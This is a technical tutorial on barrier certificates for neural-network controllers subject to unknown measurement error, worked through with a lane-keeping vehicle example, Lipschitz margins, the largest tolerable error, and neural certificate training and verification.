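# Barrier certificates for neural-network-controlled systems under unknown measurement error

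## Safety certificates for a system steered by a neural network

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a system will never reach a state it must avoid. It assigns each state a number that is zero or less wherever the system may start and positive at every state it must avoid. If the system's motion can never take that number from zero or below to above zero, the system is safe for as long as it runs.

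Engineers want such proofs for neural networks because networks now steer vehicles, robots and industrial plants, and inspecting a network's weights doesn't reveal whether it will steer well everywhere. *Formal Verification of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Zhi, Wang and Zhang, 2026) counts barrier certificates among "proof certificates", mathematical objects whose existence guarantees that a system has some property. However, the guarantee assumes that the network receives the true state of the system, while real networks receive measurements, which may contain errors.

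### The closed loop

Time runs in steps. At each step the plant, which is the control engineer's word for the physical thing under control, is in a true state x: a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. Sensors and software deliver a measured state y = x + e, where e is the measurement error. The network π turns the measured state into a control input u = π(y), say a steering angle, and the plant moves to its next state f(x, u). Put together:

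next state = f(x, π(x + e))

The controller computes its command from the measured state, but the plant moves from its true state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) model the loop this way in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, and list sensor errors, inaccurate equipment and deliberate attacks as causes of the error e. Electronic noise changes from one reading to the next and partly averages out, while drift builds up slowly and can keep the same sign for hours. If a camera replaces a direct reading, a second neural network has to estimate the state from the image. Its error depends on the scene, and is probably small on roads like those in its training data but may be large in fog.

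Measurement error is easy to confuse with disturbances and model error. A disturbance, such as a gust of wind, acts on the plant itself. A model error is a mismatch between the modelled dynamics f and the real machine, caused for instance by worn tyres. Certificate methods have dealt with disturbances from the start. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) included an unknown disturbance in the equations of motion. For model error, *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes certificates that stay valid when the dynamics deviate from the model by a bounded amount, with an inverted pendulum and a docking task as test cases.

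Measurement error affects the car only through the network, whereas a gust of wind pushes the car whatever the network does. The effect of measurement error therefore depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. One can rewrite the error as a disturbance f(x, π(x + e)) − f(x, π(x)), where f is the system dynamics, π is the network, x is the true state and e is the measurement error, but retraining the network then changes the size of the disturbance.

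A small example has all these parts. Let x be a vehicle's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, in metres, and let f(x, u) = 1.5x + u, so that without steering the distance grows by half at every step. The controller is π(y) = −y, which a neural network with two ReLU units computes exactly as ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y). (A ReLU passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero.) With a perfect measurement, the next state is 1.5x − x = 0.5x, so the distance halves at each step. With a measurement error e, so that y = x + e, the next state is 0.5x − e.

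### Three conditions and a short proof

A safety claim involves two sets of states that must not overlap. The initial set contains every state in which the system may start, and the unsafe set contains every state it must avoid. The system is safe if no run that starts in the initial set enters the unsafe set. In the example, the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the middle of the lane, and any position 2 metres or more from the middle is unsafe.

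The safe region is the set of all states outside the unsafe set. The name is slightly misleading, because a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is still in the safe region until it hits the wall. A safety guarantee therefore requires a smaller set of states from which the system will stay in the safe region, and a certificate identifies such a set.

Suppose for now that e = 0. A function B is a barrier certificate if it meets these conditions:

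1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every x in the safe region, with one fixed number λ between 0 and 1.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions in this form. Zhi and colleagues write 1 − λ in place of λ and also impose the third condition on unsafe states, which makes that condition stricter.

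The proof is by induction over time steps. Call the states of a run x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The run starts in the initial set, so B(x₀) ≤ 0 by condition 1. Suppose B(xₜ) ≤ 0 at some step t. By condition 2 the state xₜ isn't unsafe, so condition 3 applies and gives B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ λB(xₜ). Since λ ≥ 0 and B(xₜ) ≤ 0, the right-hand side is at most zero, so B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0. B therefore stays at or below zero at every step, and by condition 2 no state of the run is unsafe.

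The certified set is the set of states where B ≤ 0. Once a run is in this set, it stays there, whether or not it began in the initial set.

The proof depends only on the sign of λ, but the size of λ changes what condition 3 requires. With λ = 1, the value of B can't rise at any step. With λ = 0, every state in the safe region must land in the certified set one step later. For λ between 0 and 1, a positive value must shrink at least by the factor λ, while a negative value may rise towards zero without passing it. For example, with λ = 0.5, a value of −1 can rise to at most −0.5 in one step. Lv and colleagues describe the condition as keeping B from increasing along a run, which is slightly too strong for λ below 1 because B can increase inside the certified set.

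For the vehicle, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate. It is at most 0 within 1 metre of the middle, and at least 1 from 2 metres outwards. For condition 3, take λ = 0.5. The next state is 0.5x, so the left side is 0.5|x| − 1 and the right side is 0.5|x| − 0.5. The left side is therefore smaller by exactly 0.5 at every state, and the condition holds. More generally, |x| − c is a certificate for any c from 1 up to, but not including, 2.

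The argument has two limits. The conditions cover only the state space where they have been checked, so the plant must not be able to leave that space. Lv and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of f. Also, a candidate that fails the conditions does not show that the system is unsafe. For example, the function x − 1 breaks condition 2 at x = −2, where it equals −3, but this does not make the vehicle any less safe.

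Many papers treat time as continuous. Then f(x, u) gives the plant's velocity instead of its next state, and condition 3 becomes

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

where ∇B is the gradient of B. The left side is the rate at which B changes along the motion, so B is falling whenever it touches zero. Checking the states with B(x) = 0 is enough because a continuous path can't get from a negative value to a positive one without passing through zero. A system that moves in steps can jump across, which is why the stepwise condition has to cover more than the boundary.

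The strict inequality matters because the weak one (≤), which the main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie uses, allows false certificates. For example, if x moves at constant speed 1, the function B(x) = x³ satisfies the weak inequality at x = 0, where its gradient vanishes, but x still travels from −1 to 1. Later work, such as *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020), requires the strict inequality.

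### Where the idea came from, and how it differs from computing reachable sets

Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 paper addressed hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as a machine under digital control does. Barrier certificates had already been used to check nonlinear models, and the paper turned them into a method for proving safety. They were modeled on Lyapunov functions, a much older tool used to prove, without solving a system's equations of motion, that the system settles down.

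That paper already includes the stepwise condition in its treatment of switches. Across a switch, the new value of B may be at most σ times the old one, where σ is a fixed nonnegative number. This is condition 3 with σ in place of λ. The proof would still work under the weaker requirement that B ≤ 0 before the switch implies B ≤ 0 after it, but the stronger version makes certificates easier to compute. Once σ is fixed, any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, so the certificates form a convex set, which standard optimisation methods can search directly. Prajna and Jadbabaie searched for polynomial certificates for plants with polynomial equations. Their conditions reduce to showing that certain polynomials are sums of squares, which a computer can do efficiently.

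*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) extended barrier certificates to random systems, for which a certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set. Methods designed for polynomial systems don't suit neural controllers very well, and much of the recent work uses a neural network for the certificate too.

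The main alternative is reachability analysis. Starting from the initial set, it computes a set containing every state the system can occupy after each step, and checks each set against the unsafe set. For the vehicle, the exact sets are easy to compute. They run from −1 to 1 at the start, from −0.5 to 0.5 after one step, and from −0.25 to 0.25 after two. For a real plant with a real network, the exact sets cannot be computed, so the tool computes larger sets that are sure to contain them. The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a crude tool bounds x and u separately, each between −1 and 1, and ignores the fact that u always equals −x. It will bound 1.5x + u between −2.5 and 2.5, and report a possible accident at the first step. The next step starts from this larger set.

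Better tools keep track of the dependence between x and u, but the general difficulty remains. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that reachability usually proves safety only up to a finite time and that its approximation error may explode. The proof does cover all time when a computed set falls inside an earlier one, as happens for the vehicle after a single step. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* that reachability also avoids the computational burden of simulation-based methods, which need a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

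A certificate avoids stepping through time, because condition 3 covers one step from each state and induction extends the result to all later steps. But someone has to find B. If the system is safe, the function that equals 0 on every reachable state and 1 on all others meets the three conditions with λ = 1, so a certificate always exists. Writing that function down, however, requires the reachable set, which the certificate was meant to avoid computing. The practical question is whether a simpler function also works. Prajna and Jadbabaie acknowledged that constructing one is generally not easy and that even checking a given candidate is hard.

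### Verifying a controller or choosing its inputs

A barrier certificate is specific to one controller because condition 3 includes the network π. If the network changes, someone has to check that condition again.

A control barrier function does not fix the input in advance. It must satisfy a weaker condition, that for each state there is at least one available input u with B(f(x, u)) ≤ λB(x). *BarrierBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models can verify safety, likewise requires the barrier conditions to hold only for some value of the control input when that input is free. The function then helps to pick the input while the system runs. A common way to do this is with a safety filter, a small program that takes the input the network proposes and, if it breaks the inequality, replaces it with the nearest input that doesn't.

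In the example, when the vehicle is at x = 1, with B(x) = |x| − 1 and λ = 0.5, the inequality becomes |1.5 + u| ≤ 1, so any u from −2.5 to −0.5 is acceptable. The network's output of −1 lies in that range, and a filter would leave it unchanged. A barrier certificate proves in advance that the network's output is acceptable at every state in the safe region, so no filter has to run. A filter needs some computation at each step, but it can correct a network that sometimes gives bad outputs.

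Papers use these names inconsistently. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses "control barrier function" for a function that certifies a given control policy, which is a barrier certificate in the sense used here. Zhao and colleagues train the controller and the function together, but the resulting function is still a barrier certificate for one particular network. Sign conventions also vary. In much of the work on control barrier functions, the safe states are those where the function is positive.

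Measurement error affects a filter too, since the filter also has only the measured state to work with. In the certificate's proof, the error breaks a single step. Condition 3 applies to f(x, π(x)), and the induction assumes the plant moves there. In use, the plant moves to f(x, π(x + e)), which condition 3 doesn't cover unless e = 0.

Suppose the vehicle is again at x = 1, inside the certified set. If the measurement is off by −0.1, the network receives 0.9 and steers by −0.9, and the vehicle moves to 0.6, still well inside the set. If the measurement is off by −1.5, the network receives −0.5 and steers the wrong way, by +0.5. The vehicle then moves in one step to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is unsafe, even though all three conditions still hold as written.

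The guarantee stops holding somewhere between those two errors, and the error-free conditions don't show where. Lv and colleagues leave noisy state estimation out of their work, but remark that one can enlarge the unsafe set or tighten the margins when explicit bounds on the uncertainty are available. There may be no such bound for a sensor that drifts, or for a vision network in weather it was never trained on.

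## What measurement error does to the conditions

To cover measurement error, condition 3 has to hold for every reading the sensor might give. Choose an error bound ε, a number that the size of the error e never exceeds, and write |e| for that size. The ε-robust step condition is

B(f(x, π(x + e))) ≤ λB(x) for every x in the safe region and every e with |e| ≤ ε

with one fixed λ between 0 and 1, as before. An ε-robust barrier certificate is a function that meets this condition together with conditions 1 and 2. With ε = 0 it is an ordinary barrier certificate.

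If the state has several coordinates, the size of the error e needs a definition. Zhi and colleagues let the reading of each coordinate be wrong by up to r, independently of the others, so the possible errors fill a box. Limiting the Euclidean length of e gives a ball instead. Coordinates in different units, such as metres and radians, must be rescaled first or given separate bounds.

The safety proof is the same induction as without errors, except for the step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁. If B(xₜ) ≤ 0, then xₜ isn't unsafe, so the robust condition applies. Using it with e = eₜ, the error at that step, gives B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ λB(xₜ) ≤ 0.

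This argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so it covers noise, drift and deliberate attacks. Zhi and colleagues prove the same result for random errors. They require the step condition to hold for every error the noise can produce, however improbable, so the probabilities don't matter.

Conditions 1 and 2 don't change, because they concern the true state. Whether a vehicle has left its lane doesn't depend on the sensor reading. But the initial set has to be larger if people use the same faulty sensor to decide whether the vehicle may start. If they start it whenever the reading is within 0.2 metres of the middle of the lane, and the reading can be wrong by 0.25 metres, the vehicle may be 0.45 metres from the middle, so the initial set has to extend that far.

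The robust condition also depends on the network's behaviour up to a distance ε outside the safe region, because a vehicle just inside the limit can produce a reading beyond it. The network may have had little training on such readings.

### The vehicle with a faulty sensor

The lane-keeping example needs new numbers, to leave more room between the starting positions and the unsafe ones. Let f(x, u) = 1.2x + u, so that without steering the distance from the middle grows by a fifth at each step. The controller is π(y) = −0.7y, which a network with two ReLU units computes as 0.7·ReLU(−y) − 0.7·ReLU(y). The vehicle starts within 0.2 metres of the middle, and any position 1 metre or more away is unsafe. The next state is

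1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e

Take B(x) = |x| − c and λ = 0.5. Condition 1 requires c ≥ 0.2 and condition 2 requires c < 1. For the step condition, the worst error pushes the vehicle outwards with full strength, which puts it at a distance of 0.5|x| + 0.7ε. The condition is therefore

0.5|x| + 0.7ε − c ≤ 0.5|x| − 0.5c

The terms in |x| cancel, which leaves c ≥ 1.4ε.

With c = 0.35, the certificate tolerates errors up to ε = 0.25. At the edge of the certified set, x = 0.35, an error of −0.25 moves the vehicle to 0.175 + 0.175 = 0.35, which is the edge again, so a larger error in the same direction would move it outside the set. The smallest allowed value, c = 0.2, tolerates errors up to about 0.14, but checking only the error-free conditions would not reveal this limit. A value of 0.98 tolerates errors up to 0.7, but the certificate then proves only that the vehicle stays within 0.98 metres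 of the middle, compared with 0.35 metres for c = 0.35.

### A margin from Lipschitz constants

For a larger network, nobody can solve the step condition by hand like this, so software has to check it over a region of states and errors. A cruder version of the condition uses Lipschitz constants to remove e. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function if moving the function's input by d moves its output by at most L times d. Let L_π and L_B be Lipschitz constants of the controller and the certificate, and let L_f be one for the plant with respect to the control input u, with the state x held fixed. ReLU networks always have Lipschitz constants, and Lv and colleagues assume that the plant has one too.

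An error of size ε moves the network's input by at most ε. The command then changes by at most L_π · ε, the next state by at most L_f · L_π · ε, and the value of B there by at most L_B · L_f · L_π · ε. So the robust condition holds whenever the error-free one holds with that much to spare:

B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) − L_B · L_f · L_π · ε for every x in the safe region

For a disturbance of size δ that acts directly on the next state, a margin of L_B · δ is enough, as *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* shows for Lyapunov-barrier certificates. Measurement error first passes through the network and the plant, which multiply it by at most L_f · L_π. If that product is below 1, measurement error needs a smaller margin than a disturbance of the same size.

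For the vehicle, L_B and L_f are 1 and L_π is 0.7, so the margin is 0.7ε. Substituting this into the condition gives c ≥ 1.4ε, as before. The Lipschitz version is no more conservative here because the error can push the vehicle outwards with full strength at every position.

A bound built from the Lipschitz constants of π, f and B is usually very loose for deep networks. Each constant describes the steepest part of one function, and these steepest parts need not occur at the same state or in the same direction. The constants themselves are also overestimates. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network. The usual substitute is to multiply together a constant for each layer. Syed and Hu call this product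 arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warn that it can be overly conservative.

The first layer of the vehicle's network has a Lipschitz constant of √2 and the second 0.7√2, so the product is 1.4, twice the true value. Only one of the two ReLUs is active at a time, but the product would be the same if both passed their inputs on unchanged and the network computed −1.4y. Syed and Hu also describe a tighter method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. It doesn't help here because it covers every activation function with a slope between 0 and 1, including one that passes its input on unchanged. With 1.4 in place of 0.7, the requirement becomes c ≥ 2.8ε, so c = 0.35 proves safety only up to ε = 0.125.

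The overestimate tends to grow with depth. For randomly generated networks with 20 neurons per layer, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports a product of about 3.3 for a network with 5 layers and about 34,900 for one with 25. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the product can reach 10⁵⁰ for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier.

When the Lipschitz constants are large, the Lipschitz version tolerates very little measurement error. Let m be the lowest value of B, which is negative in any useful certificate. At the state where B = m, the next value of B can't be below m, but the Lipschitz version requires it to be at most λm minus the margin L_B L_f L_π ε. The margin can therefore be at most (1 − λ)|m|. If m = −1, λ = 0.5, L_B = L_f = 1 and L_π = 34,900, then ε can be at most 0.5/34,900, or about 0.000014. Multiplying B by 10 doesn't raise this limit,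 because L_B and |m| grow by the same factor. With λ = 1, the Lipschitz version can't hold for any positive ε.

The *Hidden Power* paper also calls the product bound tight, meaning tight over the whole family of networks with given layer norms. A particular trained network can be far less sensitive, so this need not contradict Syed and Hu. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the bound loose only for networks with unconstrained weights, so training with constraints might still give a useful product bound.

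Another way to reduce the loss is to bound the slope only near the states of interest. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes several such local bounds. Some are estimated from sampled gradients, so they are not guaranteed to hold. An exact method exists for ReLU networks, but it only works on small ones. The Lipschitz version is therefore mainly useful for small networks and for showing which quantities matter. The robust condition may still hold when the Lipschitz version fails.

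### The largest error a controller can tolerate

An ε-robust certificate is also a certificate for every smaller error bound, because it already covers the smaller errors. Every robust certificate is therefore also an ordinary one, but many ordinary certificates tolerate very little error, so robust certificates are harder to find. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, says the same of barrier functions that allow for measurement error, and adds that its authors knew of no published work that learned one automatically. Zhi and colleagues had trained some by 2024.

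For a fixed controller, let R be the set of all states that the system can reach from the initial set with errors of size at most ε. A certificate exists whenever R contains no unsafe state. Let B be 0 on R and 1 on all other states, with λ = 1, as in the certificate for any safe system without errors. From a state in R, every allowed error leads to another state in R, so the step condition becomes 0 ≤ 0. From a safe state outside R, the right side is 1 and B never exceeds 1, so the condition holds.

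Conversely, if a certificate for ε exists, the induction proves that no sequence of errors of size at most ε can drive the system into an unsafe state. So an ε-robust certificate exists exactly when errors of that size cannot make the system unsafe. The construction needs λ = 1, because with a smaller λ the certificate's value would have to drop below 1 within one step from every safe state outside R.

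R can only grow as ε rises. So if the system is safe with perfect measurements, there is a largest tolerable error ε*, and a certificate exists for every error bound below ε* but for none above it. Above ε*, some sequence of errors makes this controller steer the system into an unsafe state, so no B can prove safety, however large its network or long its training. Tolerating larger errors requires a different controller. ε* can be infinite, for example if the plant is safe without any steering and the network ignores its input.

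For the vehicle, ε* = 5/7, or about 0.714. Some c below 1 satisfies the requirement c ≥ 1.4ε whenever ε is below 5/7. Nothing above 5/7 works, because the error could be constant at −ε. The next state is then 0.5x + 0.7ε, and the position approaches 1.4ε, closing half the remaining distance at each step. If ε is above 5/7, then 1.4ε is above 1, so the vehicle passes 1 after finitely many steps. For example, with an error of −0.8 and a start at 0.2, the positions are 0.66, 0.89 and 1.005, so the vehicle is unsafe at the third step.

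A drifting sensor also produces a constant error, so the worst case here can occur without an attacker. If the error instead alternates between +0.8 and −0.8, the vehicle ends up swinging about 0.37 metres to either side and stays safe. The ε-robust condition limits only the size of each error, so it treats both kinds alike and is stricter than necessary if the error is known to average out quickly.

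At exactly ε = 5/7, the vehicle is still safe because it approaches 1 but never reaches it. However, no continuous function can be a certificate for this value of ε. The reachable positions come arbitrarily close to 1, and B is at most 0 at all of them, so a continuous B would also be at most 0 at 1. That position is unsafe, so B must be positive there. The discontinuous function that is 0 at distances below 1 metre and 1 at all other distances is a certificate.

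This matters for neural certificates, since ReLU networks compute continuous functions. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) notes that, in continuous time, some safe systems have no differentiable barrier certificate. It proves that one exists if the system remains safe under small changes to its dynamics, its safe region is bounded, and a gap separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) drops the requirement of a bounded safe region. Its proof first builds a function that may be discontinuous, then refines it into a smooth one.

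*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) gives a version for discrete-time systems. If a system is safe under every disturbance of size up to δ, and its reachable set doesn't come arbitrarily close to the unsafe set, then a smooth certificate exists for every disturbance bound below δ. Liu adds the disturbance to the next state, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ε*. It does apply to measurement errors up to ε if the system can also withstand arbitrary disturbances slightly larger than L_f · L_π · ε, which again may be a much stricter requirement. Liu acknowledges that his certificate condition is weaker than the usual one, since it requires only that B stay at or below zero.

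In practice, nobody can compute ε* for a realistic network, because that requires the reachable set. But each certificate gives a lower bound on ε*, and each unsafe simulated run gives an upper bound. For B1, a standard test system, Zhi and colleagues found a certificate for errors up to 0.1 in each coordinate. At 0.2 they found none, and 43 simulated runs became unsafe, so ε* is between 0.1 and 0.2. Their pendulum controller had a certificate for perfect measurements, but 675 runs failed with errors of only up to 0.01.

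If the search finds no certificate and no run fails, the controller may still be safe. This happened with the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, at an error bound of 0.01. Relaxing the conditions so that the proof could look two steps ahead then produced a certificate. The existence argument shows that a one-step certificate with λ = 1 also existed, though it may be discontinuous. The first attempt therefore failed because of the search or the form of the certificate, not because of the controller.

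### What an unknown bound can mean

All of this treats ε as given. Saying that the bound is unknown can mean several things, and they call for different guarantees.

In the simplest case, the largest possible error is constant but unknown, as with a new sensor whose maker hasn't published a figure. Engineers don't need the exact figure, because a certificate for one bound also covers all smaller bounds. They can look for a certificate with the largest ε they can manage. For the vehicle with c = 0.98, the certificate shows that the vehicle is safe as long as the error never exceeds 0.7. Someone still has to show that the sensor meets this condition, but showing that an error stays below a generous limit is probably easier than finding its exact maximum.

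A bound can also grow over time, as it does when a lens gets dirty or a gyroscope drifts. A certificate then holds only until an error exceeds the bound it was made for, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. With c = 0.35, the vehicle stays within 0.35 metres of the middle until the first error above 0.25. It is still within that distance when the error occurs, so a certificate for a larger bound can take over, provided that its certified set includes all these positions and that it covers the step at which the error occurs. No sequence of such certificates can cover errors above ε*.

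In other systems the bound depends on the state. For example, a camera may locate a vehicle accurately in the middle of a lane but poorly near the edge. The survey describes work by Dean and colleagues that assumes a known function ε(x) bounding the error at each true state x. Replacing ε with ε(x) in the step condition leaves the proof unchanged. The estimator can also return a set of possible states instead of a single one. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) takes this approach, and its safety theorem assumes that the set always contains the true state.

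Using ε(x) can give a much better certificate than using its maximum everywhere. Suppose the vehicle's error is at most 0.1 + 0.5|x|, which approaches 0.6 at the edge of the safe region. With a constant bound of 0.6, the certificate |x| − c needs c ≥ 0.84. With the state-dependent bound, the largest distance after one step is

0.5|x| + 0.7(0.1 + 0.5|x|) = 0.85|x| + 0.07

Choosing λ = 0.85 cancels the terms in |x| and leaves 0.07 ≤ 0.15c, so c only has to be at least about 0.47. The vehicle provably stays within half a metre of the middle instead of 0.84 metres. However, ε(x) may be as unknown as ε was.

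Finally, the error may be random with no hard bound. A normal distribution, for example, allows errors of any size, so no finite ε covers this case. From any safe position, an error of −2.2 metres would carry the vehicle past 1 metre in a single step. Such an error may be very unlikely, but its probability is never zero, so over unlimited time the vehicle becomes unsafe with probability 1.

One response is to choose a bound that the error rarely exceeds. *Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a bound q such that the error of the state estimate stays within q at two successive moments with probability at least 1 − α. Such a guarantee weakens over a long run. If each reading independently has a 99% chance of staying within the bound, the chance that 100 readings all do so is only about 37%. Once an error exceeds the bound, the certificate no longer rules out an accident, though one may not occur.

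The other response is to certify a probability directly. Zhi and colleagues give several theorems for this, using a different kind of certificate. In one theorem, the certificate B is never negative, is at least 1 on unsafe states, and rises on average by at most a fixed amount k per step. The probability of staying safe for T steps from x₀ is then at least 1 − (B(x₀) + kT).

For the vehicle, one can take B(x) = x². If the error averages zero and has standard deviation σ, the average of B after one step is 0.25x² + 0.49σ², so k = 0.49σ² is enough. With σ = 0.05 and a start at 0.2, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is 1 − (0.04 + 0.1225), or about 84%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the actual probability is far closer to 1, because the vehicle soon settles to a typical distance of about 0.04 metres from the middle and the unsafe positions are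 about 25 times further out.

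## Training a neural certificate and proving it correct

For the vehicle, a few lines of algebra were enough to find a certificate and prove it correct. For larger systems, B is usually a neural network too, trained on sampled states, and a separate program then checks the conditions at every state. Training is fairly quick, but only the check guarantees that the conditions hold. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call this check the main computational bottleneck.

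### A loss with one term per condition

Training minimises a number, the loss, that measures how badly a candidate B breaks the conditions at the sampled states. It is the sum of three averages:

- over sampled initial states: ReLU(B(x) + η₁)
- over sampled unsafe states: ReLU(η₂ − B(x))
- over sampled safe states: ReLU(B(f(x, π(x))) − λB(x) + η₃)

The margins η₁, η₂ and η₃ are small and nonnegative. Each term is zero where its condition holds by at least its margin, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of B to reduce the total. Training doesn't require simulating long runs, because the third term needs only one step from each sampled state.

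*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind with λ = 1, and adds a fourth term because its certificates may rise for a few steps before they must fall. Zhao and colleagues (2020) use the same loss to train the controller π. Because π appears in the third term, they can also use the gradient to adjust its weights to make the certificate valid. To cover measurement error, the samples become pairs (x, e) and π(x) becomes π(x + e). Random pairs rarely include the worst error, so robust training methods search for it.

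In continuous time, the third condition applies only where B = 0, and a random sample almost never falls there. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, therefore applied the third term to a belt of states where B is close to zero. They found that training could then produce a B with no samples in the belt, which makes the third term zero whether or not the condition holds. They instead rewarded samples in the belt where B falls, rather than penalising those where it rises.

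### Why a low loss proves nothing

The loss depends only on the samples, while the conditions cover every state. Take the vehicle with positions sampled every 0.1 metres from −2 to 2, and the candidate

B(x) = |x| − 0.35 − 40·ReLU(0.025 − |x − 1.05|)

The last term adds a narrow dent between 1.025 and 1.075 metres, which a network can form with three extra ReLUs. No sample lies in the dent, so the loss is zero even with all three margins at 0.15. But B(1.05) = −0.3, so this candidate's certified set includes the unsafe position 1.05 metres.

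A low but nonzero training loss is even weaker evidence than zero loss that the certificate is correct, because one large violation among 10,000 samples adds only a ten-thousandth of its size to the average.

Samples can be enough for a proof if B has a known Lipschitz constant L_B. Every position in the example is within 0.05 metres of a sample, so if L_B is 1, a zero loss with a margin above 0.05 proves the first two conditions everywhere. This argument doesn't rule out the dent, because B has a slope of 41 there and the margin would have to exceed 2.05. The number of grid points also grows quickly with the number of state variables, from 41 for one to nearly five billion for six.

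Trained candidates sometimes fail verification. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues checked 24 candidate networks on four test systems and found seven invalid. Zhao and colleagues trained a controller and certificate for a path-following car with all three margins at zero, and the pair failed verification. After they raised the margin on the third term to 0.01 and continued training, the new pair passed. The first failure may have been a real violation or a result of the verifier's approximations.

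### The loop of learner and verifier

When the check fails, it usually yields a counterexample, and throwing that away would waste it. The standard procedure is a loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Sample some states and train B on them.
2. Search the whole state space for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If there is provably none, stop, because B is a certificate.
4. Otherwise add the counterexample to the samples and go back to training.

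The vehicle with the faulty sensor illustrates one round of checking and retraining. Suppose B(x) = |x| − c and λ = 0.5, and training on perfect measurements ended at c = 0.3, which meets all the error-free conditions. With ε = 0.25, the check finds a violation at x = 0.3 and e = −0.25. The vehicle moves to 0.15 + 0.175 = 0.325, where B = 0.025, but the step condition allows at most 0.5 · B(0.3) = 0. The penalty for this pair is 0.175 − 0.5c, so training raises c to 0.35, where the penalty vanishes and the next check finds no violation.

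One counterexample is enough here because B has a single adjustable number. In a larger network, correcting B at one state can make it fail at another, so the loop is not guaranteed to end.

Peruffo and colleagues refined the loop so that the verifier checks the conditions on the initial and unsafe states first, and turns to the harder third condition only if both pass. The program also generates a cloud of points near each counterexample and moves them along the gradient towards worse violations, which gives the learner more information than a single point would. On an obstacle-avoidance problem with three state variables, the loop succeeded with 500 initial samples and about 20 seconds of training, while an earlier method that trained on a uniform grid needed about 2.1 million samples and 3,165 seconds. In 100 runs on each of eight test systems, the loop never took more than two rounds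 on seven of them, and took at most ten on the eighth.

Wooding and colleagues give a small example of a complete run. They trained a network with four hidden neurons on 1,000 samples, and the verifier found a counterexample. They then added 20 points within 0.1 of the counterexample and retrained. The second candidate B passed their relaxed conditions, which let B rise briefly, but failed the ordinary ones.

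### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can check whether any state violates a condition, expressed as a formula over real numbers. Z3, a widely used solver, can determine exactly whether such a state exists if the formula contains only polynomials, but it cannot handle sines or exponentials, which dReal can. If dReal reports that no solution exists, this proves that no state violates the condition. If it returns δ-sat, this means only that a solution exists after the constraints are loosened by a small number δ, so the reported counterexample may be spurious. Peruffo and colleagues accept such points because they do no harm as extra training samples, but the points are not reliable evidence that a given B is wrong.

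Verification time depends heavily on how complicated B is. In 2020, Peruffo and colleagues verified a certificate for a system with eight state variables in about 75 seconds over two rounds. But the certificate's network had only two neurons with first-order activations, so B was a linear function plus a constant, and the system had no neural controller. The solver is much slower on more realistic networks. Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal on certificates with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons each. It took 635 seconds for one and 1,820 for another, and timed out on a third.

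Training can make the solver's task easier. Zhao and colleagues noticed that B can fall quickly just because the plant moves fast, even when it moves almost parallel to the boundary of the certified set. A small approximation error in the gradient of B can then reverse the sign of B's rate of change. They added a loss term that divides this rate by the lengths of the gradient and the plant's velocity vector, so that the motion has to cross the boundary at a clear angle.

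### Sums of squares

If the plant, the controller and B are all polynomials, one can prove an inequality by writing the difference of its two sides as a sum of squares. For the vehicle, take B(x) = x² − 0.1225, which has the same certified set as |x| − 0.35. Let λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Then

λB(x) − B(0.5x − 0.7e) = (0.5x + 0.7e)² + 0.98(0.0625 − e²)

The square is never negative, and neither is the second term when |e| ≤ 0.25. This proves the ε-robust step condition for every x without sampling or splitting. With B and λ fixed, the software only has to find the number 0.98 and the square. Larger problems have many such unknowns, but the constraints on them form a linear matrix inequality, a convex condition that standard solvers handle efficiently.

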